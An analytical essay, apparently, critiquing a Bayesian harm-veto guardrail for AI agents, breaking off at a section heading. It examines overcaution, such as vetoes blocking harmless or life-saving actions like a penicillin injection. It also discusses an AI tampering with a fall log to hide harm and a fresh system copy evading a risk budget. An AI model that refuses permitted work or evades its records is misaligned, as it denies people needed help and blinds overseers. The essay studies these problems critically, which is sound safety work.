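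The threshold rule does better here because, with independent data and distinct hypotheses, it eventually stops making false vetoes. Once the true hypothesis has a posterior probability above 1 − α, every other hypothesis falls below the threshold α and can no longer block an action. An agent that learns from its own actions isn't guaranteed to reach this point, because its data are not independent. False hypotheses may stay in its set forever alongside the true one.

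Bengio and colleagues consider independence unrealistic and prefer to make fewer assumptions where safety is at stake. That seems right for an agent, but it means giving up the only one of the two results that guarantees the evidence will settle the matter.

### How low the threshold has to be

The condition α < δ · P(i\*) can require a very small α. With 1,024 hypotheses of equal prior weight and an accepted chance of failure of δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. Doubling the number of hypotheses or halving δ halves this limit.

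The guarantee weakens quickly at larger α. The propositions guarantee a probability of about 1 − α / P(i\*) that the true hypothesis remains able to block actions throughout. For 1,024 hypotheses with equal prior probability, the guaranteed probability is 99% at α = 0.00001, 90% at 0.0001 and 49% at 0.0005. Above 1/1,024, or roughly 0.001, the formula is negative, so there is no guarantee. Thresholds of 0.01 or 0.1 may still work in practice, but none of these propositions supports them.

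Equal prior weights also make α easier to set. With unequal weights, the designers have to know the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and they don't know which hypothesis is true. At best, they can choose the lowest prior weight for which they want protection if the hypothesis turns out to be true. If the hypotheses are computer programs, as in Bengio's first premise, a common prior halves the weight for every extra bit of program. A true hypothesis 100 bits long, about the length of twelve characters of text, then has a prior weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and α has to be below 4 × 10⁻³².

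How many hypotheses keep a veto at a given α? Suppose α = 0.1 and the leading hypothesis has a weight of 0.5. Each further hypothesis that passes the test raises the running total by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. From this Bengio and colleagues derive an inequality that allows at most seven. The true maximum is slightly lower, because the weights also have to decrease down the list. If N hypotheses keep a veto and the leader has weight p, then

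N ≤ 1 + (1 − p) / α.

That gives six, which happens when five rivals have a weight of 0.1 each. The formula makes it easy to compare a convenient threshold with one that satisfies the guarantee for 1,024 equal priors:

| Weight of the leading hypothesis | Most vetoes at α = 0.1 | Most vetoes at α = 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 (all equal) | 10 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1,024 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1,024 |
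| 0.99 | 1 | 251 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 26 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 3 |

With the lower threshold, a system can be 90% sure which hypothesis is true and still have to satisfy all 1,024. These are maximums, and the actual number depends on how the remaining weight is spread. The right-hand column shows how many hypotheses can block an action when the chance of failure is limited to 5%. The system must become almost certain before that maximum starts to fall, and an action that is harmful under even one of the 251 remains blocked.

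A low threshold also takes more computation. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating I^α is much harder than approximating the posterior. A sampler that draws hypotheses in proportion to their weight needs 25,000 draws on average to find one with a weight of 0.00004. If the sampler misses the true hypothesis, the guarantee fails even if the threshold was correct.

### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these guardrails on a toy bandit problem small enough for exact calculation. An agent repeatedly chooses one of 10 options, called arms, and receives a reward. Each arm has a random subset of 10 possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's mean reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and each pull adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists.

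The bandit explodes if the reward from a pull exceeds a fixed limit, set at the expected mean reward of the best arm. An explosion ends the episode and counts as a death. Episodes last at most 25 steps. The agent picks arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards, so it tends to pick the dangerous ones.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several values of the limit C on acceptable risk:

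| Guardrail | Rejects an arm if its chance of explosion exceeds C under |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule (Proposition 4.5) | the most pessimistic hypothesis in I^α |
| Rule for independent data (Proposition 3.3) | the hypothesis with the highest product of weight and risk |
| Posterior predictive | the average of all hypotheses, by weight |
| Cheating | the true hypothesis, which the other guardrails do not know |

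If a guardrail rejects every arm, the episode stops there. Stopping is the default action, and it earns nothing more.

When α was near 0, the threshold rule rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. This happened even at larger values of C, because the most pessimistic estimate tended to be well above the true risk. When α was near 1, the rule rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Reward rose with α up to a point, but at C = 0.1 and high α the trend began to reverse because agents died too early to collect much.

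At middling values of α, the threshold rule performed much like the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes with less reward and more deaths, sometimes with the reverse. This is disappointing because the guardrail's plain averaging is easier to compute. The rule for independent data was about as conservative as the threshold rule at low α. The independent-data rule's assumptions do not hold in this setting, because the agent's choices change as it learns and two different lists can predict the same rewards.

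The cheating guardrail used the true risk of every arm and had almost no deaths at low C, but it had many at C = 0.1 because the limit applies to each pull separately. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 pulls with a 10% risk each would kill the agent in about 93% of episodes. Preventing this requires a lower C or a risk budget for the whole episode, since better hypotheses would not help.

#### Why the low threshold blocks nearly everything

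The description of the bandit is complete enough to work out what happens at the first step. The explosion limit comes to about 4.1, which gives these risks:

| Mean reward of the arm | Chance of explosion per pull |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 81% |

When C = 0.1 and α is low enough for the guarantee, any of the 1,024 hypotheses can block an arm at the start. One of them is that each feature an arm has adds 1 to its mean reward, so the guardrail rejects any arm with three or more features. Only about 5% of arms have fewer. In about 57% of episodes, the guardrail rejects all 10 arms, and the episode ends before the first pull.

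The cheating guardrail would permit about 53% of arms at the same C. About nine in ten arms that are acceptable under the true hypothesis are therefore wrongly vetoed at the first step.

The number of hypotheses has little effect here. Any arm that is too risky under some list is also too risky under the list on which every feature adds reward, so the other 1,023 lists block no additional arms. That list is the most pessimistic hypothesis, and it blocks 95% of the arms by itself.

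If the agent is allowed to pull an arm, the rewards give it evidence about that arm and, unlike yes-or-no verdicts, about blocked arms that share its features. But this evidence accumulates slowly relative to what a low threshold requires. Suppose a false hypothesis adds one rewarded feature to the true list. Each pull of an arm with that feature shifts the log-odds against the false hypothesis by 0.5 on average. If the false hypothesis starts with the same weight as the true one, reducing its weight to 0.00004 takes about 20 such pulls. A random arm has the feature only half the time, so the agent would need about 40 steps, but an episode has 25. At α = 0.1, it would need about nine steps.

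While it remains plausible, a single such hypothesis can raise an arm's apparent mean reward from 2 to 3. This raises the apparent risk from 1.7% to 13%, which is enough for a rejection at C = 0.1.

#### Caution and reward in the experiment

Bengio and colleagues tied harm to high reward in the experiment to imitate cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Caution was therefore bound to reduce reward, because the guardrails veto the highest-reward arms first. Even the cheating guardrail has to give up those arms.

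The size of the loss depends on the setting. An agent that runs errands would lose less than the bandit agent did if its most useful errands were also its safest, while a system that proposes new drugs might lose as much.

The bandit setting was otherwise favorable to the rule, because the true hypothesis was always in the class, its prior weight was known, and the posterior was exact. A real system would have none of these advantages.

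Bengio and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the risk estimates. They had the agent choose arms uniformly at random over 10,000 episodes, without rejections or deaths, and recorded how often the most pessimistic estimate in I^α was above the true risk. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the propositions guarantee, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. A guardrail with a high threshold can therefore look cautious on average while underestimating large risks.

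### Overcautiousness as an open problem

The propositions limit how much the guardrail can underestimate harm, but not how much it can overestimate it. For example, a guardrail that assigns every action a harm probability of 1 satisfies the inequality in Proposition 4.5 but never permits anything.

Bengio and colleagues list this first among six open problems. They worry that a simple hypothesis may class harmless actions as harmful and yet remain consistent with an arbitrarily large dataset, and they ask whether one can bound how much this hampers the agent. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Bengio's summary of the paper for a general audience, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, also lists the problem first, as "Moderate overcautiousness".

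A useful bound would resemble the coverage results for selective classification. It might limit the share of acceptable actions that the guardrail rejects, or the reward it loses compared with the cheating guardrail. The exploding bandit shows that, at least early on, no such bound can hold for every class of hypotheses at a threshold that satisfies the guarantee. The guardrail rejected most acceptable arms at the first step of that example, even with a correct prior and no approximation error. A bound would therefore need further assumptions, such as a class without extreme hypotheses, or enough safely gathered evidence to rule them out before the agent has to act.

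*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper from the same programme, instead proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts without pursuing goals, as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that an action leads to harm and reject the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. If a policy is harmful under some interpretations, the guardrail can identify the safest option. It can also refuse questions whose premise is too improbable, especially if harm could follow, because probabilities conditional on a nearly impossible premise are unreliable. This closes a gap in the protection, but it can only increase the number of false vetoes.

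*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper from the same programme, defines the guardrail precisely. Bengio and colleagues now use a single posterior estimate of harm instead of the maximum over a plausible set, and a dangerous interpretation raises that estimate according to its weight. The symbol α now means the increase in the log-odds of harm, compared with giving no answer, at which the system withholds its output. One implausible hypothesis is less likely to stop the system because no hypothesis can automatically block an output.

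Using log-odds can still make the guardrail very cautious about very small risks. An output that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to three in a million increases the log-odds by about 1.1, as does one that raises it from 25% to 50%. With a trigger of 1, the guardrail would withhold both. The definitions allow designers to round very small probabilities up to a fixed minimum. If they set that minimum above three in a million, the first output would pass. The minimum then affects how overcautious the guardrail is as much as α does.

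The central theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. It measures danger by how much the guarded system increases the log-odds of harm compared with a system that never answers. A predictor whose guardrail withholds every answer doesn't increase them, so it counts as safe. Any limit on false vetoes would have to come from the separate argument that the predictor is accurate.

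LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement by the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the predictor without solving the problem of overcautiousness. An accurate predictor removes the false vetoes that come from bad estimates. But when the evidence is thin, even an accurate estimate is uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues recommend abstaining in safety-critical settings when uncertainty is large. They also want conservative margins to allow for approximation errors, and each margin makes the trigger block more harmless outputs. For future work, they propose estimating the size of those errors directly so that the trigger can adapt around safety-critical decisions. If the trigger also relaxed where the estimates are reliable, it would block fewer harmless outputs.

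## Harm hypotheses that evidence does not eliminate

Bengio argues that as a system gathers data, the set of hypotheses compatible with the data generally shrinks exponentially. For example, a hypothesis that is wrong about 10% of labelled cases has a 0.9 to the power 100, or about 0.003%, chance of fitting 100 randomly chosen cases. If a million such hypotheses start in the plausible set, about 27 remain after 100 cases, and almost certainly none after 200. To catch wrong hypotheses that the neural network still rates as plausible, Bengio would have developers sample hypotheses from the network, check them against data, and use any mismatch to correct the network. On this view, false vetoes are mostly temporary, and the lasting danger comes from hypotheses missing from the set.

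The calculation depends on the hypothesis getting 10% of *labelled* cases wrong. A hypothesis that gets every labelled case right will survive any number of them, but it can still be wrong about every action the system would otherwise take next.

Bengio notes in his own post that even infinite observational data can be consistent with several causal models, or accounts of which variables directly cause which. He uses this to argue for keeping many hypotheses instead of one, but it also means that the data may never rule out some of the wrong ones.

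Suppose the errand-runner reads the elderly woman's diary, which lists her tablets and headaches over 100 days without giving times. She took a certain tablet on 40 days and had a headache on 30 of them. On the other 60 days she had 6 headaches. If the tablet causes headaches, bringing her one gives her a 75% chance of a headache that day. If headaches lead her to take the tablet, bringing her one leaves the chance at her overall rate of 36%. With a 50% limit on the chance of a headache, the first hypothesis blocks the errand and the second permits it. A longer diary with the same proportions would not show which hypothesis is right. Giving her the tablet on randomly chosen days would, but the veto forbids that while the first hypothesis is plausible.

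### Harm where nobody can check

People can reliably label an action only if they can tell what it did. Under what we can call the confusion hypothesis, an action is harmful if it injures someone *or if people would not understand what is going on*. People understood every case that has a reliable label, so the second condition never applies to those cases, and the confusion hypothesis agrees with a plain injury hypothesis on all of them. The two differ when an AI designs a drug by a method that no chemist can follow, because the drug is then harmful under the confusion hypothesis, however good it is.

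Bayesian updating cannot separate the confusion hypothesis from the true one if both assign the same probability to everything the system observes, because the odds between them never change. Suppose the confusion hypothesis starts with a hundredth of the true hypothesis's weight, and the data eliminate all the others. It ends up with about 1% of the total weight. That is above a threshold of 0.00004, so it can veto actions permanently.

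The confusion hypothesis is worse than one that forbids flu jabs because it blocks the actions that people couldn't have worked out for themselves. Those actions are largely why a system more capable than people is useful.

History counts against the crude hypothesis that harm occurs whenever people don't understand how something works. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and on the whole it did them good. A narrower hypothesis, that harm occurs whenever people could not verify the outcome, is consistent with the aspirin case because people could tell that their pain went away. No record of outcomes can refute this narrower hypothesis, because it doesn't apply to any outcome that somebody has verified.

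Bengio doesn't want people to label examples of harm, since an AI could too easily overfit them. He would have it infer what harm means from the whole of human culture, perhaps after a democratic process has set out in natural language which kinds of harm matter. One of his models for such a text is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This should help with disputes over meaning, since few people would call their own failure to understand something an injury. But the confusion hypothesis can also be a claim about the world, that whatever people can't check tends to injure them in ways they don't notice. No definition of harm rules out that claim, and it may sometimes be true.

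### Harm and the record of harm

The Bayesian guardrail paper contains a pair of hypotheses with the same structure, and here it is useful that both survive. In one, harm is what has occurred, and in the other it is what someone or something has recorded as having occurred. If the woman wears a pendant that logs falls, "she fell" and "the log shows a fall" lead to the same predictions while the pendant works. If the odds between them start at 2 to 3, they are still 2 to 3 after a million entries. Bengio and colleagues warn against expecting the first hypothesis to prevail naturally, even if the records contain no mistakes.

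When the recording fails, the evidence counts against the hypothesis that people care about. Suppose the battery dies, she falls, and the log shows nothing. The "occurred" hypothesis includes the assumption that falls get into the log, so suppose the empty log has a probability of 1% under it and 99% under "recorded". One such entry moves the odds from 2 to 3 to 2 to 297, and three move them to about 1 to 1.5 million, well below a threshold of 0.00004. The guarantee from the previous section gives no protection here, because it covers the hypothesis that generates the data, which is "recorded" once the pendant has failed.

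However, Bengio and colleagues show that both hypotheses stay in the set I^α until the recording first fails, with a probability that approaches 1 as α approaches 0. If tampering with the record counts as harm under "occurred", the veto blocks it, even if the log would show no harm afterwards. The system can therefore try at every step to avoid a first act of tampering, which would also prevent any later ones.

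This protection requires the "occurred" hypothesis to class tampering as harmful in itself, because taking off the pendant injures nobody. It also requires that the recording not fail by accident, because a flat battery shifts the odds as much as sabotage does, and the result covers only the time before the first failure of any kind.

Keeping "recorded" in the set has a downside too, because the rule could then block an improvement in the woman's safety. A second sensor in the hallway would detect falls that the pendant misses, but more falls would then appear in the log, which counts as more harm under "recorded".

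The trusted data eliminates neither the confusion hypothesis nor "harm occurred", because each has a rival that predicts the data equally well. The data therefore can't show that the first is a nuisance and the second a safeguard. A system that dropped every hypothesis that had never predicted better than its rivals would lose both.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A capable model might already contain information about whether she fell, whatever the log shows. Getting the model to report such information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the standard example, developers train a model to predict what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the model may well represent the theft internally, since predicting the picture requires modeling the trick. The developers then train a second component, a reporter, to answer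 "is the diamond still there?" from the first model's internal state, using cases in which people know the answer.

Two different reporters can do equally well in that training, one that reports where the diamond is and one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. They would give different answers in the case of the taped photograph, but the photograph also fools the people who supply the labels.

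The veto partly avoids this problem, because the developers can keep both reporters and forbid any plan after which either one reports the diamond missing. The gullible reporter does not weaken security, since it can only add vetoes. This is an advantage over training a single reporter and hoping it is the faithful one.

Letting any plausible harm hypothesis block an action works only if the set of hypotheses includes the faithful reporter. A broad set will also include a reporter that outputs "missing" whenever a person could not follow the plan, which is the confusion hypothesis again. The developers need a set that includes the faithful reporter but excludes this one, although both fit every label. Including every possible harm predicate is safe but blocks every untried action. Finding a set that contains the right account of harm and still permits useful action looks about as hard as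 learning that account directly. It is perhaps a little easier, since the set may contain wrong accounts as long as they seldom block anything valuable. But labels alone don't identify such a set, just as they don't identify the right account.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the guardrail paper, makes a similar complaint about checking that the true theory is in the class. This check would require establishing that the system's model of the world is adequate for everything relevant to harm, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the guarantee. The note adds that the guarantee has no approximate fallback if the true theory is missing. This is slightly too harsh for independent data because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the posterior weight then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. That offers little reassurance, though,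 since a theory can predict the camera feed perfectly and still be wrong about the theft.

In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio described a newer approach, which is to train a model to assign probabilities to claims in natural language. The model would estimate what is probably true instead of what a person would say next. "She fell" and "the log shows a fall" would be separate claims with separate probabilities, and people could ask about either. This at least removes the ambiguity of a single output called "harm". But when the log is wrong, whether the probability of "she fell" tracks her actual falls still depends on how the training generalises to cases without trusted answers. Wiblin notes that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice.

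### How much a simplicity prior removes

When the data can't distinguish between two hypotheses, their relative weights depend on the prior. Bengio suggests a simplicity prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit. The confusion hypothesis is the true hypothesis plus an extra clause. If the clause takes k bits and the data eliminate every other hypothesis, the confusion hypothesis's weight settles close to 2 to the power −k. At a threshold of 0.00004, a clause of 15 bits, which is less than two characters of text, is enough to stop the confusion hypothesis from blocking the action.

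A threshold of 0.00004 is too high for the safety guarantee to hold under this prior. The upper limit on the threshold α falls as the prior weight of the true hypothesis falls. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe and δ = 5%, the limit is about 2^−104. The confusion hypothesis can then block actions unless its extra clause takes at least 105 bits, which would make it more than twice as long as the true hypothesis.

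However long the true hypothesis is, the clause alone has to be about four bits longer. A true account of how actions injure people would include a good deal of biology and psychology, so it would be far longer than 100 bits, while "or nobody understands it" is short. A simplicity prior can therefore remove this kind of hypothesis in practice, but only at thresholds for which the propositions give no guarantee.

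The prior can also favour the wrong hypothesis in a pair. A log entry is simpler to describe than a fall. If "recorded" is 15 bits shorter than "occurred" and the two fit the data equally well, a threshold of 0.00004 removes "occurred", and the system is then free to take the pendant off. A simple theory that wrongly classes harmful actions as harmless is more dangerous than one that wrongly classes harmless actions as harmful.

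### Small ensembles

Computing exact posteriors is infeasible for large networks, so one substitute is to train several networks from different random starting points and treat each as a sample from the posterior. If this approximation is roughly right, elaborate Bayesian methods improve on a handful of networks mainly by finding hypotheses with very low posterior probability, which are also the hypotheses in dispute.

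Suppose every network in an ensemble classes an action as harmless. The hypotheses under which it is harmful may still have considerable weight in total:

| Networks that all class the action as harmless | Largest total weight of dissenting hypotheses, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 75,000 | 0.004% |

For an ensemble of N networks to have a 95% chance of including a hypothesis, that hypothesis needs a weight of at least 1 − 0.05^(1/N). An ensemble of four will miss a hypothesis with a weight of 1% about 96% of the time. Missing the confusion hypothesis lets the system continue working, but missing "harm occurred" removes its objection to tampering. Small ensembles avoid paralysis by leaving out unlikely hypotheses, whether or not they are true.

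Treating the networks as independent samples is also optimistic, because networks with the same design and training data may all rely on the same cue, such as the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. Diversification, the technique used in the later work on that game, can address this by training networks that fit the same examples but rely on different features.

More disagreement among the networks makes it more likely that one of them has the right concept, but it also produces more vetoes. In the extreme case, two networks agree on every labelled action and disagree on all others. One or the other then classifies each new action as harmful, so the veto blocks every unfamiliar action. Two networks are enough to have the same effect as admitting all possible predicates. Developers therefore have to decide how much disagreement to train for, but they can't use the labelled cases to do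 so, because both networks classify all of those correctly.

An explicit posterior would let designers vary the plausibility threshold with the stakes, setting it very low for surgery and higher for groceries, but they can move the cut-off of an ordinary trained classifier or an ensemble in the same way. In each case, the risk estimates have to be reliable on unfamiliar actions. When a classifier estimates a 1% risk, harm may follow 1% of the time for familiar actions but far more or less often for unfamiliar ones. A Bayesian posterior is no more reliable on unfamiliar actions unless its prior happens to suit the world.

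### Hypotheses that people can read

Bengio also wants hypotheses to be human-readable, but this does little against the confusion hypothesis, which is close to the old human advice to leave alone what you don't understand. His prior already favours theories that people have written down, because the AI can describe one briefly by citing, for instance, a paper or an encyclopaedia entry. Picking one entry out of a million takes about 20 bits. Bengio expects the data to weed out bad human theories such as conspiracy theories, but the narrow version of the confusion hypothesis contradicts no data.

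Being able to read a harm hypothesis is more useful after it has blocked an action. A chemist who sees that a predicted liver injury is holding up a new drug can order a test. If the only obstacle is a clause about nobody understanding the synthesis, the data can't settle the question, but she may reasonably decide to give the clause no weight. She is then responsible for telling a nuisance from a safeguard, and she might get that wrong, especially if the drug is worth a lot of money.

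Even if she can read a hypothesis, she may not be able to judge it. Bengio allows parts of a theory to remain implicit, such as the result of running an algorithm. He notes that the laws of quantum physics can be stated briefly, but nobody can solve them exactly for more than a few atoms, so chemists rely on approximations, some of them purely numerical. A harm hypothesis could likewise contain only familiar concepts while its prediction about the new drug depends on a calculation that no chemist can follow. She would know which hypothesis was blocking the drug but could not tell whether it was right.

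## When doing nothing is also condemned

While a harm hypothesis holds up a new drug, the people who need the drug go without it. The veto is safe only if the default action is harmless. Often it isn't, and the rule provides no good way to handle those cases.

### One patient and two options

Suppose a medical AI runs an island clinic at night. A patient comes in with a fever and a stiff neck, and the boat to the hospital doesn't leave until morning. The AI can give her a penicillin injection or withhold it. She may have bacterial meningitis, which will kill her by morning unless she gets the injection. She may have flu and a severe penicillin allergy, in which case the injection will kill her. Or she may have flu and no allergy, in which case either choice is fine.

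| Option | Meningitis | Flu and allergy | Flu only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the injection | harmless | harmful | harmless |
| Withhold it | harmful | harmless | harmless |

If acting and doing nothing could each plausibly cause harm, the rule permits neither, even though the AI must do one or the other.

If the harm hypotheses apply only to actions, nothing blocks withholding the injection, so the system withholds it. Say meningitis has a weight of 20% and the allergy 2%. Among 1,000 such patients, injecting everybody would kill 20, and withholding from everybody would kill 200. Better evidence can widen this gap. If tests lower the allergy's weight to 0.01% and leave meningitis at 20%, the allergy is still above a plausibility threshold of 0.004%. The system would then let 2,000 patients in 10,000 die to avoid killing one.

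Measuring each option against what would happen if the system did nothing doesn't help. Withholding the injection is doing nothing, so it can't turn out worse than that baseline, and inaction gets the same exemption as before. The injection is still blocked, because a single hypothesis is enough to block it and under the allergy hypothesis it leaves the patient worse off than doing nothing.

The veto works well when there is a mild third option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The veto blocks B and C and permits A, which is the natural answer, but the island clinic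 has no option like A.

Part of the trouble is that the rule tests each option in isolation. Lee-Stronach shows in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a rule of this kind can treat a more wrongful and a less wrongful act alike once both are over the limit, even when the agent has to choose one of them. A 1% limit on average risk would rule out both the injection (2%) and withholding it (20%), whereas comparing the two risks would favor the injection. Under the single-hypothesis veto, though, even a comparison would end in a tie, because the veto uses the worst hypothesis for each option, and both of those hypotheses make the patient's death certain. To break the tie, the system has to consider how probable the hypotheses are and find the break-even point between the two risks, so a single hypothesis no longer has a veto.

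The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the principle calls for action against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. Sunstein argues that this forbids every option, including inaction. A regulator that approves a new drug risks side effects, and one that waits for more trials risks the lives of patients who needed it sooner. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

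One reply is to apply the principle only to catastrophes. Sunstein defends a narrower version along these lines, and Bengio's original rule is similarly limited to major harm. This works if only one of the options could be catastrophic. For example, releasing an engineered virus might kill millions, while postponing the release would only delay its makers. It doesn't work in the island case, where the patient may die either way.

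There is also a respectable case for exempting omissions on principle. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose that AI systems should respect negative rights, which protect people from harmful interference. They leave out positive rights, which entitle people to something such as education, because they think those duties naturally fall to the state. On this view, an AI that withholds penicillin has violated nobody's rights. Its usefulness is a separate matter, which depends on the goals that developers give it.

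That seems fair for an AI that tutors children or designs bridges. But the AI on the island is the only one on duty, and whoever put it there presumably wanted it to take over the nurse's duties along with her job. Giving the AI a helpful goal wouldn't save the patient either, because the constraints remove options before the system pursues its goals. If the injection might violate the patient's right to life under one plausible hypothesis, the AI can't give it, however strongly its goals favor curing her.

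### The two skiers

Ethicists have long disputed a similar rule. *Deontologists* hold that some kinds of act, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would prevent more acts of the same kind, and *absolutists* hold that such acts are wrong whatever the consequences. Jackson and Smith (2006) argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that absolute prohibitions can't adequately account for risk.

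An absolute prohibition that covers any chance of a violation forbids nearly everything. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that whatever you do now might break a promise you made years ago and have forgotten, so an absolute ban on any risk of promise-breaking would rule out every action. If the prohibition covers only violations that are certain to occur, it hardly ever applies, since almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a threshold, which forbids an act if the probability that it violates the prohibition is above some level t.

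Jackson and Smith test the threshold with two skiers heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Your moral theory lets you kill someone who is trying to murder others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a danger without knowing it. You can't tell which kind either skier is.

Suppose t is 10% and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, because 8% is below the threshold. You may shoot the second for the same reason. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

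1 − (1 − 0.08)² = 15.4%,

so you may not shoot both. If you are a good enough shot to hit both with one bullet, the theory seems to allow two shots and forbid the single one. The exploding bandit, with its 10% limit on each pull, ran into the same arithmetic.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply on the deontologist's behalf that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately, because what matters is what each person could object to. Neither skier faces more than an 8% chance of being wronged, so on this view you may shoot both. But the difficulty returns if two acts threaten the same person.

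In a more troubling counterexample from Huemer, a soldier can end a just war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Because no inhabitant of any city faces more than a 10% risk, a per-person rule with a 10% threshold favors the missile.

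In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney keeps the threshold but treats shooting both skiers as two choices to be judged separately, even if one bullet carries out both. He compares it to a machine with four buttons, where a single press can settle two questions. The first button sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, the second steals $1,000 from a corporation for charity, the third does both and the fourth does neither.

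This removes the contradiction, but Tarsney admits that it has a drawback. Suppose you can't shoot the skiers separately and must either hit both with one bullet or let both go. Now there really is only one choice, and the rule forbids the shot because its risk is 15.4%. Twenty people die because you can't fire twice, even though one bullet would have been enough to save them.

Tarsney also gives an argument for a threshold of 50%. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you have tickets to a big game. Suppose also that keeping a promise is better than any ordinary pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any ordinary disappointment. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so the argument rules out the game. If the chance is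 49%, the game is more likely to give you at least a good afternoon, so the argument no longer rules it out. Tarsney concedes that 50% looks far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person, and he leaves room for stricter principles.

If a death counts the same however it comes about, the same test selects the injection on the island, because the patient has a 98% chance of surviving with it and an 80% chance without it. But if killing her is worse than letting her die, the test rules out neither option, because only withholding the injection is certain to avoid the worst outcome. Distinguishing acts from omissions is therefore enough to bring back the deadlock, even without a veto.

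#### Risk budgets

A single limit on the total risk from everything an agent does, like a risk budget for the bandit's whole episode, could eventually block every further risky action. Huemer considers a similar limit for criminal trials, under an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. Suppose the total risk of convicting an innocent person may not exceed 10%, and courts convict only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.01%, which is a far stricter standard than any real court uses. If every conviction carries a risk of just under 0.01%, the courts can convict only about 1,053 people before they have to acquit everybody.

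An AI that runs errands with a 0.01% risk each would likewise have to stop for good after about 1,053 errands. Huemer also asks whose acts should count toward the limit on total risk. If other people's acts count, one jury's verdict can prevent another jury from convicting. If only the agent's own acts count, the standard of proof depends on who happens to be on the jury. The second answer leaves a loophole for an AI, because a new copy of the system could start with no accumulated risk and continue where the old one stopped.

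A fixed risk budget still makes sense for a bandit with 25 pulls, because the game ends after the last pull. A system that runs indefinitely will use up any fixed budget unless the risk of each action keeps falling. Once the budget is gone, the outcome depends on what the system does by default.

### The paralysis argument

*The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) starts from the view, held by many non-consequentialists, that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for conferring benefits, and that doing harm is worse than merely allowing it. Almost anything a person does will have many indirect effects that nobody can foresee. Some of them will be harmful, and she usually has no more reason to expect benefits than harms among them. It seems to follow that she should do as little as possible.

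Take a trip to the shops. It holds up a few drivers, which changes when some couples conceive and therefore who is born. Suppose that over the centuries these different people cause 1,000 deaths that would not otherwise have happened and prevent 1,000 others. Somebody who weighs harms and benefits equally can ignore the whole business. But if harm counts double, the trip has the equivalent of 1,000 deaths against it, and she should stay at home and lie still. (Lying still changes the future too, but the argument treats most of that as allowing harm.)

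Mogensen and MacAskill regard this conclusion as absurd. They think the most promising response is to accept a very demanding duty to do good, focused on the long term. Someone who devotes her life to improving the distant future has reason to expect more benefit than harm, so the premise that the two balance no longer holds. The benefits may have to be much larger than the harms. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* describes a principle that forbids killing one person to save three but permits killing one to save billions, because the ratio of benefit to harm is then high enough.

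This solution is harder to apply to the veto, because the veto has no such ratio. Some harm hypotheses define harm by the balance of good and bad effects, as the welfare hypothesis did for the errand-runner. But if even one plausible hypothesis counts every death an action causes as harm, the veto forbids an action that saves a billion people and indirectly kills one.

A better model of the world can make this worse. A crude harm hypothesis covers only what happens to the person in front of the system. One that correctly traced the effects of a trip to the shops, including those on traffic and conception, would give a very high probability that the trip eventually causes somebody's death. Designers therefore have to limit which effects count, for example to those within a year. That would stop the system from blocking the trip on these grounds, but it would also allow a building material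 that causes cancer after twenty years. Counting only deaths in excess of those expected under the default avoids this problem, but it again exempts the default, as on the island.

### The AI that can't land a burning plane

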